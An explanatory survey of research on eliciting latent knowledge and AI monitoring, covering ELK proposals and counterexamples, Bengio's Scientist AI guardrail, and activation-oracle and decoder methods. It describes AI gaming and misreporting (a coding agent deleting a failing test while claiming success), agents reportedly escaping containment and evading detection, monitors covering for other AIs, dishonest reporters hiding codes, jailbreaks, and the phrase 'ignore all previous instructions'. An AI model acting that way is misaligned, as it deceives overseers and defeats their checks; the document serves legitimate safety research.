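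The second step is supposed to give honesty a small advantage by labeling examples in two ways. For the simple label, a person answers the question. The careful label combines camera footage, answers from several people and help from AI. The agreement condition uses only examples where the simple label is correct, but the full training set includes some where the careful process caught a mistake. An AI that predicts the simple labels fails on those examples. Predicting the careful labels would still work, but Christiano hoped the careful process would be complicated enough to make an AI that does this longer than the honest one. The third step protects honest answers from labeling errors. People judge only pairs of answers where one is clearly better, and the AI helps them find out how they might be wrong.

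Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, looked for ways the first step could fail. Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) attributes most of the problems to the agreement condition, which a dishonest AI can also use to save bits. It could use the condition to check that its world model is logically consistent, and so avoid specifying part of that model. An honest AI could check for both consistency and agreement, but the two checks may rule out many of the same possibilities. In that case, the bits saved no longer make up for the bits needed to specify honest translation. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

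A more serious problem is that a dishonest AI could use the condition to require that one part of each training example predict the rest. That requirement may determine most of the world model, including how people use language, with almost nothing extra. Hubinger proposes to fix this by applying the condition to all possible inputs instead of the training data.

This repair fails for another reason. Honest and human answers should differ on questions people can't understand, so the AI needs a test for which questions people *should* understand. Testing whether they *do* give the right answer would make the condition trivially true, and a better test may take many bits to specify. Worse, the AI could describe people who understand nothing. The condition would then never apply, and it would save no bits to offset those that honesty requires. Hubinger calls this problem "rocks for brains" and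 considers it basically fatal to the repaired version.

An AI could save bits even when it describes people who do understand things. Nobody in the training data lives for a million years, and specifying what a person would do at that age might take many bits. The AI could avoid this by describing people who never choose to live that long. Hubinger found a change to the procedure that would double the number of bits this kind of avoidance takes, but suspected that the change might not be enough in severe cases.

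The savings also depend on how the AI divides its parameters between the two stages, because specifying the division can take bits. Hubinger thought that letting the network grow during training, with a penalty proportional to its size, might solve this. He was also hopeful about finding a simple test for basic facts that people should know, which would deal with the rocks.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had listed so far, and the center then described new ones. Most entries explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

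One popular idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. When two situations produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in only one, the direct translator's answer changes, unlike the human simulator's.

A dishonest reporter can produce this variation by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a computer generates random choices. Suppose a person watching the video would see a 5% chance of a hidden theft. The reporter could use arbitrary digits from the predictor's state to report a theft in 5% of such scenes. Its answers would vary with the state but be unrelated to which scenes contained a theft.

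Other entrants tried to reward useful variation, for example by having a second AI guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, which would be hard if the answers looked random. But the reporter could hide a code for the second AI in its choice of words. Restricting the reporter to short, fixed answers prevents this. The center then had to assume a more elaborate trick, in which the reporter encodes information in claims that no observation can settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The center awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to make this extra assumption.

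Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so the honest answer would have to change suddenly too.

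Another prizewinning approach trains a series of reporters on successively stronger predictors. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. Each new predictor differs only slightly from the last, so updating the honest reporter should require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. Training would therefore penalize the size of each update instead of the reporter's total complexity. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

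The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modeling the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking moving objects and later also track individual cells, averaging the two predictions. The cell-based predictions may have little influence at first, so the predictor changes gradually. But the honest reporter needs a new translation for the cells, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor happens to store them.

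### From the worst case to ordinary training

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor, which may not hold in an ordinary training run. If translation is simple or fast in real networks, a plain penalty on complexity or computation time might be enough. Some counterexamples need further assumptions, such as a predictor with a very short description. Developers could measure whether these assumptions hold, which is one reason Christiano and his co-authors give for doing the theory even if it never produces a solution.

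Their advice for a real system is less strict than the standard in their game. They would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the reassuring answer a person would give, so even a single alarm should be taken seriously. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. Requiring the reporters to agree would be worse, because it could favor the human simulators among them. For large models that carry out their own learning or planning internally, the team expected even the combined approach to fail without further research.

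Still, they thought the problem might be solvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In 2021, the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something inside the predictor links the two facts, perhaps just a strong connection between two neurons. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent.

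Training could then favor reporters whose consistency has a short explanation, or one that lies in the predictor instead of the reporter. This might be hard to cheat, since a reporter that invents consistent stories would be consistent because of its own reasoning about what the training rewards. Researchers would need a way to find and compare such explanations inside a network, and the team admitted that it could not yet say exactly what counts as a "reason" for consistency.

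## Training an AI to explain what people say instead of imitating it

The proposals of 2021 and 2022 started with an existing predictor and tried to add an honest reporter to it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, wants to change how the predictor learns from human text. His *Scientist AI* would treat what people write as evidence to explain, and would estimate which explanations are true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea at length. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, has since worked out the theory in more detail.

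### Why the monitor should have no goals

Bengio thinks that both stages of ordinary training can give a model goals that nobody chose. People write to persuade, to please and to protect themselves, so a model may acquire these drives in pretraining along with facts. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's answers.

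There is some evidence for this. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training on text mentioning undesirable behavior makes a model more likely to reproduce it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. These incidents don't show which stage of training was responsible.

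A monitor trained the same way could have the same problem. If it had learned to seek approval, it might give its overseers a reassuring report. If it had preferences about what happens to AI systems, it might cover for the system it was supposed to check. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, predicted that companies would automate AI research, have the AI monitor itself, and feel reassured when it flagged nothing.

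Bengio's solution is to build an AI that understands without having goals of its own. We can use the laws of physics to predict where an apple will fall, and those laws contain no preference about where it lands. Human behavior is a harder subject, but Bengio argues in *Introducing LawZero* that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one.

### Claims and facts

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would learn to repeat them, and every repetition would make the problem worse. They propose rewriting the data before training, in a step called *contextualization*. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" could become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true and which a model can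 safely learn from.

After this step, every record has one of two forms. A *factual statement* reports a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. A *communication act* reports that someone said something, along with the source, place and date. Anything doubtful becomes a communication act, and so do strings that aren't claims, such as "Hello!"

The model then has to explain the records. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the possible causes must include "X is true". This is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly, but the model can infer it because it helps explain what people did observe. So for each claim, the model has to estimate both whether it is true and whether someone would make it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio named the writer's intentions as another possible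 cause.

The two forms also let a developer ask two kinds of question. Asking how likely someone is to write X gets a prediction of human behavior, roughly what a language model would give. Asking how likely X is to be true is supposed to get the model's own estimate. If the separation holds, the developer can avoid the human simulator by asking in the factual form.

### One sentence from record to verdict

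Suppose a coding agent writes, "I fixed the bug, and all the tests pass." Its developer wants to know whether to merge the change into a live product. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the 2026 paper's design.

Contextualization turns the sentence into a communication act: "On May 4, the coding agent wrote in its merge request that it had fixed the bug and that all the tests passed." The developer also runs the tests and compares the old code with the new. Both are computations, so their results enter as facts. The tests pass, but the test that used to fail is gone.

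A component called the *Explainer* proposes statements that could account for these records. It has to include "The agent fixed the bug", because the agent claimed this. It might add "The agent misread the error and wrongly believed it had fixed the bug" and "The agent wanted the change approved whether or not the bug was fixed". The last statement puts a hypothesis about the agent's goal in plain words, alongside the innocent explanations, and the Explainer can propose it without sharing that goal.

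The *Predictor*, written *Q*, then gives each statement a probability. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. The prior, *P*₀, assigns probabilities before any data are seen and favors causal models with short descriptions. The posterior is the result of updating the prior on the data using the rules of probability. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a model of the whole world, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates it. The network's training loss reaches zero only if *Q* matches the posterior on every question.

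To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that exactly one of the three explanations is correct.

| Explanation | Probability before seeing the deleted test | Chance that the agent would delete the test | Probability afterwards | Chance that merging causes an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fixed the bug | 80% | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| It made an honest mistake | 15% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| It wanted approval regardless | 5% | 36% | 45% | 60% |

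Multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 0.016, 0.006 and 0.018, which add up to 0.04. Dividing each product by 0.04 gives the updated probabilities. The deleted test raises the probability of the unflattering hypothesis from 5% to 45%, because an agent with that goal would be much more likely to delete the test.

The chance of an outage is an average over the explanations:

0.40 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.35

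A real system would repeatedly sample small sets of explanatory statements and average the results. It could return those statements along with the average, so an auditor would see that 27 of the 35 percentage points come from the hypothesis that the agent wanted approval regardless.

Finally, the *guardrail* compares this risk with the risk of doing nothing. If the chance of an outage without the merge is 5%, merging raises the odds from 1:19 to 7:13, about tenfold. The guardrail blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold the designers chose.

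The guardrail applies to the Predictor's own answers too. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a wider use of the guardrail, in which the Scientist AI examines other AI systems' actions, responses and history and blocks what it judges harmful.

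We can never check the 45% against a record of what the agent intended. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer how probable they are. But "The posterior probability of this intention is below 50%" is a mathematical claim, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. Training can therefore push the Predictor toward judging that claim correctly. If the prior or the data are misleading, even a correct posterior can give the wrong impression of the agent's intentions.

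In this use, the Scientist AI is more like an auditor than a translator, because it infers the agent's goal from what the agent says and does. Activations are direct measurements, so they could presumably go into the data as facts, but the Explainer would then also have to translate them.

### No reward for consequences

A forecaster can be accurate by changing the world instead of understanding it. LawZero gives the example of a player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. If developers scored the Predictor on whether its forecasts came true after release, training would favor self-fulfilling forecasts.

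*Consequence-invariant* training is meant to prevent this. The developers fix the dataset before training starts. After that, nothing in the training may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of its answers. This also applies when the developers choose between saved versions at the end. If they later observe the effects of the Predictor's answers, they may add those observations to the dataset for the next training run as ordinary records.

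The Predictor must still forecast the effects of its own answers for the guardrail to work. Training therefore treats a released answer as imposed from outside, with questions of the form "If the released answer were 70%, how likely would this event be?" Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely given everything in the past, a consequence-invariant training process treats a Predictor exactly as it treats the counterpart obtained by swapping those futures. The process therefore can't favor the one that brings about a particular future.

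Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction influenced by the published forecast. To steer the number to +10, a predictor would have to push it up whenever it was below 10 and down whenever it was above. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't do this, because any push at +5 must be matched by an opposite push at −5. But it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally likely alternatives that the symmetry can swap it with, and the paper doesn't analyze this for realistic cases.

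In addition, the requirement applies only to the training process. The paper proves that the exact posterior has the symmetry, but an imperfect Predictor will make asymmetric errors and almost certainly won't have the symmetry at the start of training.

### The safety bound

If training reached the exact posterior, the system would be as safe as that posterior with its guardrail, and the designers would still have to show that this is safe enough. But real training stops before that point, and it might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

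The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event (a logarithmic measure of its probability) by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They then group all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. The theorem states that at every step of training:

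probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

Of the randomly initialized networks that training could start from, some share in each loss band is dangerous. *R*_shell is the largest such share in any band, and *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

Suppose *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is 1,000. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If *C*_bad were 100 million instead, the limit would be one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

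Within each band, training can raise the dangerous share to at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands can't exceed that product either. The argument depends mainly on the claim that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues give no measured value for either, and acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They expect *R*_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event is severe harm to 100 users. Suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

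The paper gives this figure only to convey scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Assuming independence would be a mistake, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. For example, a Predictor that generally underestimates slow psychological harm could misjudge thousands of conversations because of that one bias. An appendix allows for something similar. Its estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are gets weaker if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks with similar loss already vary a lot. This looks like the most vulnerable part of the argument, because a few broad biases seem much easier to acquire by accident than 10,000 separate ones.

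The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training receives no signal about consequences. Training could still concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that affects it, such as the size of their gradients. Researchers could test whether such features predict danger among networks with similar loss.

They could also train many networks and search the same loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

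Even a small bound would leave several risks uncovered. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimate, so it misses hazards for which the data contain no evidence. It also excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The designers would still have to show that many answers, each just under the guardrail's threshold, don't add up to a large risk. Someone also has to define the harmful event, and Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that withstands optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, though they think their guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

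### Would the truth variable mean truth?

Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records would be communication acts. The Predictor would see few plain facts about subjects such as politics or people's motives, and might not learn what "X is true" means in those areas. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden truth variables give the Predictor practice, since every claim in the data forces it to use the factual form. They also expect facts to be good explanations. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact can account for what many people write about it, whereas a model based only on the speakers has to explain each of them separately.

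This may not be enough. People's beliefs usually affect what they write more directly than the truth does. If nobody can detect tampering in the SmartVault, nothing people write depends on it, so explaining the text doesn't require distinguishing "the diamond is safe" from "people would believe the diamond is safe". The Predictor would have to learn the difference from physical measurements and general knowledge of causes.

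Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalize a hidden meaning of this kind, because it would have to fit measurements, proofs, translations and contradictory claims from many sources, which they think the intended meaning would compress better. But Christiano and colleagues had already found hypothetical cases in which a preference for short descriptions favors the human simulator. Which meaning is simpler in a real network is an empirical question, and the 2026 paper treats its answer as an assumption to test. One suggested test compares pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

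When an audience member asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He said he had arguments that the meaning of the hidden variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule out that it would. He suggested checking their meaning against a normal language model. This would catch gross errors, but it would be less useful for the SmartVault, because a normal language model is itself trained to imitate people.

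### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

Training might also produce an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that pursues a goal of its own even though the training objective contains none. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would either appear in the Explainer's statements, where an auditor could read it, or require a sustained, coordinated pattern of false safety judgments, which the loss penalizes and the bound treats as rare. A rationale that only sounds good would not help the optimizer much, because the Predictor assigns a probability to every statement in the argument and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. This reply is only as convincing as the case for a small *R*_shell, since it depends heavily on the bound.

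The design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and its designers don't claim it does. The Explainer can report only what it can put into words. Bengio describes the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computation, people could trust a confident "true" or "false", but that the network might answer "unknown" about something it had worked out.

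He considers this sufficient for safety, because the guardrail can block any action unless the Predictor is confident that the risk is low. That may be so, but a guardrail that often outputs "unknown" would also block many harmless actions, and developers under commercial pressure might then loosen it. The argument also holds only in the limit of infinite data and computation. For finite systems, the paper relies on safety margins but doesn't specify their size.

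### Who sorts the facts from the claims?

The whole design depends on contextualization, yet the 2026 paper gives only requirements for it, not a complete algorithm. An error could be serious because the Predictor would treat a false claim as certain if it were labeled as a fact. As safeguards, the paper proposes treating most sources as communication acts, checking the data for suspicious records, and having the system abstain more often when it is unsure.

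The examples suggest that the boundary between verified facts and communication acts is hard to draw. The paper says that scientific theories people communicate should count as communication acts, so that the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. But it also gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Scientists inferred both from a large body of evidence, not from a single measurement or a proof. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to treat a claim as verified, and this decision would affect what the Predictor can question.

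The labels offer some protection against attackers. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Scientist AI receives only the fact that somebody wrote them. An attacker who corrupted the labeling program could do much more damage, and the paper does not rule out such an attack.

### Outside criticism

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that appears to respond to the 2025 paper, argues that honest answers can be dangerous too. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might truthfully describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. A guardrail could block this answer if it detected the danger. Fornasiere and colleagues also propose preventing the public from asking what an agent would do, and using a second copy of the Scientist AI to filter out harmful questions.

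Another objection in the post is that a system that only observes can't learn what causes what, because the same correlation can fit several causal explanations. One commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so human text supplies some of the missing assumptions. Another response was that the system would then be an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist. The objection is weaker for established science, because the data can include the results of past experiments, but it still applies to new questions, including those about the motives of a new kind of AI.

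According to the same post, training on human text brings back the risk that the model will play a malicious character. Contextualization is supposed to let the Predictor know about such characters without acting them out. Nobody can tell from the design alone whether a trained network would maintain this separation.

Wiblin doubted Bengio's suggestion that the Scientist AI might also be more capable than current systems, because the leading companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small changes to their existing methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has also begun to extend the design to agents. The system would use the Predictor to find the action most likely to achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover this use.

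### Cost and evidence

The monitor would probably have to be very large. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that it must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, as TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, training one at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that Canada and Germany committed C$300 million in September 2026. The money pays for more researchers and computing power, but it is well short of the estimated training cost.

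LawZero therefore planned to demonstrate the method on existing open-source models first. This can't test the whole argument, because the theorem concerns a Predictor that begins as a random network and learns only from contextualized data, whereas an open-source model has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues say that retraining such a model could still provide evidence about whether their method makes it safer and more accurate than ordinary training does.

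The 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest guardrail as still being built.

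## Training an AI to put another model's activations into words

The Scientist AI is still mostly a theory, but researchers have already built several translators for ordinary language models. These translators are language models, often copies of the target with some further training, that take the target's activations as input. Human answers are of little use for training them, because nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means. Researchers instead set up situations in which they already know the answer, check the translator's predictions against text or behavior, or have a second model rebuild the activation from the translation. Each of these training signals also rewards some behavior other than honest translation.

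### Answers that researchers know in advance

When a researcher tells a model to talk like a pirate, the model's activations probably contain information about that instruction, which the researcher already knows. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt built a training set from such facts in *LatentQA* (2026, first released in 2024). They tell the target model to adopt a personality or follow a rule, and then have it take part in a conversation. They record its activations and pair them with questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". They then train a second model, the decoder, to give the known answer when it receives the activations and the question.

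In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question in ordinary language. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target's activation, *a*, to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, *o*:

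*o*′ = *o* + ‖*o*‖ × *a* / ‖*a*‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, which is a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. If *o* has length 10 and *a* has length 200, the formula shrinks *a* to length 10 before adding it. The oracle can therefore accept activations of different sizes from different layers. It can also accept the difference between two models' activations and describe what further training changed.

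Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three kinds of task. The first was the LatentQA task. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which requires no labels and works with any text. Training used about a million examples and took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

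The oracles were not trained on any activations from fine-tuned models (models given further training on a narrow set of examples), yet they could recover some of what fine-tuning had added. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of the four tasks, the oracles did at least as well as every other method, including methods that only prompt the target. More varied training usually helped, and training on all three kinds of task gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

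An oracle can earn its reward without translating anything the target worked out. Suppose the pirate model has written "Arr, matey." The oracle might recover those words from the activations and infer that the speaker is a pirate, as anyone reading the conversation could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. It resembles the human simulator's method because the answer depends only on the visible text. Training an oracle to predict neighboring tokens directly encourages text inversion.

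In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers asked oracles why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning. Some answers were correct, but an experiment with edited text suggested that these mostly restated nearby keywords. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer also doesn't show how certain the oracle is.

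In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame some of these problems on the training data. They think the activations often lack the answers to LatentQA's questions, which may teach the oracle to guess. The questions are also about the details of a prompt rather than the target's own reasoning. Predicting the next words of a web page has a similar flaw, because the preceding text is often sufficient.

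For the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. For example, if a model is about to notice an error, its activations might show this before its text does.

On the team's benchmark, where guessing scores 0, the new questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. The researchers then trained on text the target had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. Together these changes brought the score to 0.435. The stronger injection also raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

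Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal, though they found the new oracles much easier to use. The contribution of the extra layers is also unclear. The paper reports a gain of about 0.05, but the workshop abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* says oracles reading several layers had lower training loss without doing substantially better on later tests.

The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a false answer. "Is the model hiding something?" contains a hypothesis, and the oracle may elaborate on it regardless of what the activations encode. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) avoids this by having one model turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model answer the question from that text alone. But the first model is trained to reconstruct the target's input, so the method rewards text inversion. An auditor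 who already has the input would learn little from even a perfect reconstruction.

### Predictions that researchers can check

Researchers know the answers only for situations they have thought to set up. Observing what a model does next is much easier and requires no labels. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a two-part translator to predict this behavior. The *encoder* reduces the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to a short list of concepts. The *decoder*, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives only that list.

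The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, one for each concept. For every token, it calculates how strongly the activation points in each direction, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then converts those 16 scores into a vector that the decoder can read, and all other information in the activation is lost.

The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages of web text. Llama reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder processes Llama's activations from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens. This trains the encoder to keep concepts that help with the prediction. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their job or marital status.

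The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to support a particular answer. An auditor can also inspect the list of concepts. A separate automated process writes a description of each concept from passages where it is active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) introduces a way to describe sparse autoencoder features without these passages, by training a model to write a description from the feature's direction alone.

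The researchers tested whether the decoder could report things that Llama would not. They asked Llama for prime numbers it had not memorized, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama tended to invent a clever calculation when they asked whether it had used a shortcut. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often, but it did best when they removed the 16-concept limit and gave it the full activations.

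Results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, were also mixed. When the harmful request was framed as a dream, the decoder identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another jailbreak, removing the limit on list length more than tripled the decoder's success, so short lists can leave out information an auditor needs, even though they are easier to inspect.

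The concept lists sometimes offer a second source of evidence. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A concept described as relating to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate process wrote the description. But the description also mentions periods, so the concept may have been active because of periods rather than legal content.

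A more convincing example comes from Llama's mistakes with decimals, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which suggests that these concepts affected Llama's answer.

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both LatentQA and predictive concept decoders, argues for a research program he calls *scalable end-to-end interpretability*, which is based on this kind of training. Earlier interpretability agents relied on general-purpose models with no specific training for the work. Steinhardt would instead train an assistant on a task that requires understanding the target's internals, such as predicting its behavior or the effect of changing a neuron. Researchers could then scale up the training with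 more data and computing power. He expects such an assistant to become better than people at understanding a particular model.

Steinhardt offers this as a compromise between interpretability researchers who want tools that solve measurable safety problems and those who want a complete account of how networks compute. The assistant would have to learn a great deal about the network to predict it well, and people could judge its answers by testing them. A restricted channel, such as the concept list, would let people see what information the answers rely on. Training could also reward explanations that help a person predict the target. That reward would depend on the target's behavior rather than on whether the person likes the explanation.

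The scaling results partly support this argument. The decoder recognized more jailbreaks as its training data increased. But the interpretability of the concepts began to level off after about 100 million tokens, and a sparse autoencoder with 50 active features overtook the 16-concept encoder on this measure. Huang and colleagues suspect the prediction task may be too easy for the encoder to keep improving. If so, researchers will need harder tasks as well as more data.

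Prediction also rewards a translator for being right for the wrong reasons. In one example, the conversation's hidden instructions implied that the user was a man. The relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which could help the decoder answer "male" but might lead a person reading the list to think that Llama had those names in mind. Another weakness is that in the first stage of training, the decoder predicts the next words on the web page, whether or not Llama would have written them. When the researchers had the decoder match Llama's own predictions instead, it worked slightly worse.

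Even perfect predictions wouldn't distinguish between aims that lead to the same behavior, such as producing working code and getting a high score. A translator would earn the same reward for naming either one.

A newer method addresses part of this problem by asking what the target would do in other circumstances. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), also from Huang's lab, Transluce, describes an *observer*, an extra role within the target model. The observer has access to the same weights and activations as the assistant that talks to users. It learns to predict facts about the assistant's next reply and to identify personality traits that the researchers have secretly given the assistant. The researchers check the predictions about the next reply against five sampled replies.

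Researchers then use reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason about changes to the prompt. The observer estimates how likely the assistant is to show a behavior after an edit, and the researchers run the edited prompt several times to measure how often the behavior occurs. The penalty is the square of the difference between the two, so the observer can't reduce it just by sounding plausible. If the assistant shows the behavior in 80% of the runs and the observer estimated 60%, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04.

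On five tests of behavior such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged 0.907 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An activation oracle averaged 0.796, and a more capable outside model that read only the transcripts averaged 0.828. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored below 0.7, so the observer's advantage probably comes partly from sharing the assistant's weights. The observer did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it averaged 0.719, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.823, still below 0.907.

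Sharing weights also makes the observer less independent. Training the observer changes the assistant, so the researchers regularly train the assistant to keep giving its original responses. More importantly, if the assistant had a hidden aim, the observer meant to report it would be part of the same network. Training on questions whose answers researchers can check might also teach the observer to be honest about that aim, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

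### Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

A translation should contain enough information to recover what it translates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea as a training signal in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design, called Consistency Lens, in 2023.

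A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The *verbalizer* is a copy of the target. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and a program replaces one of the prompt's tokens with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, without seeing the target's input or a question from the auditor.

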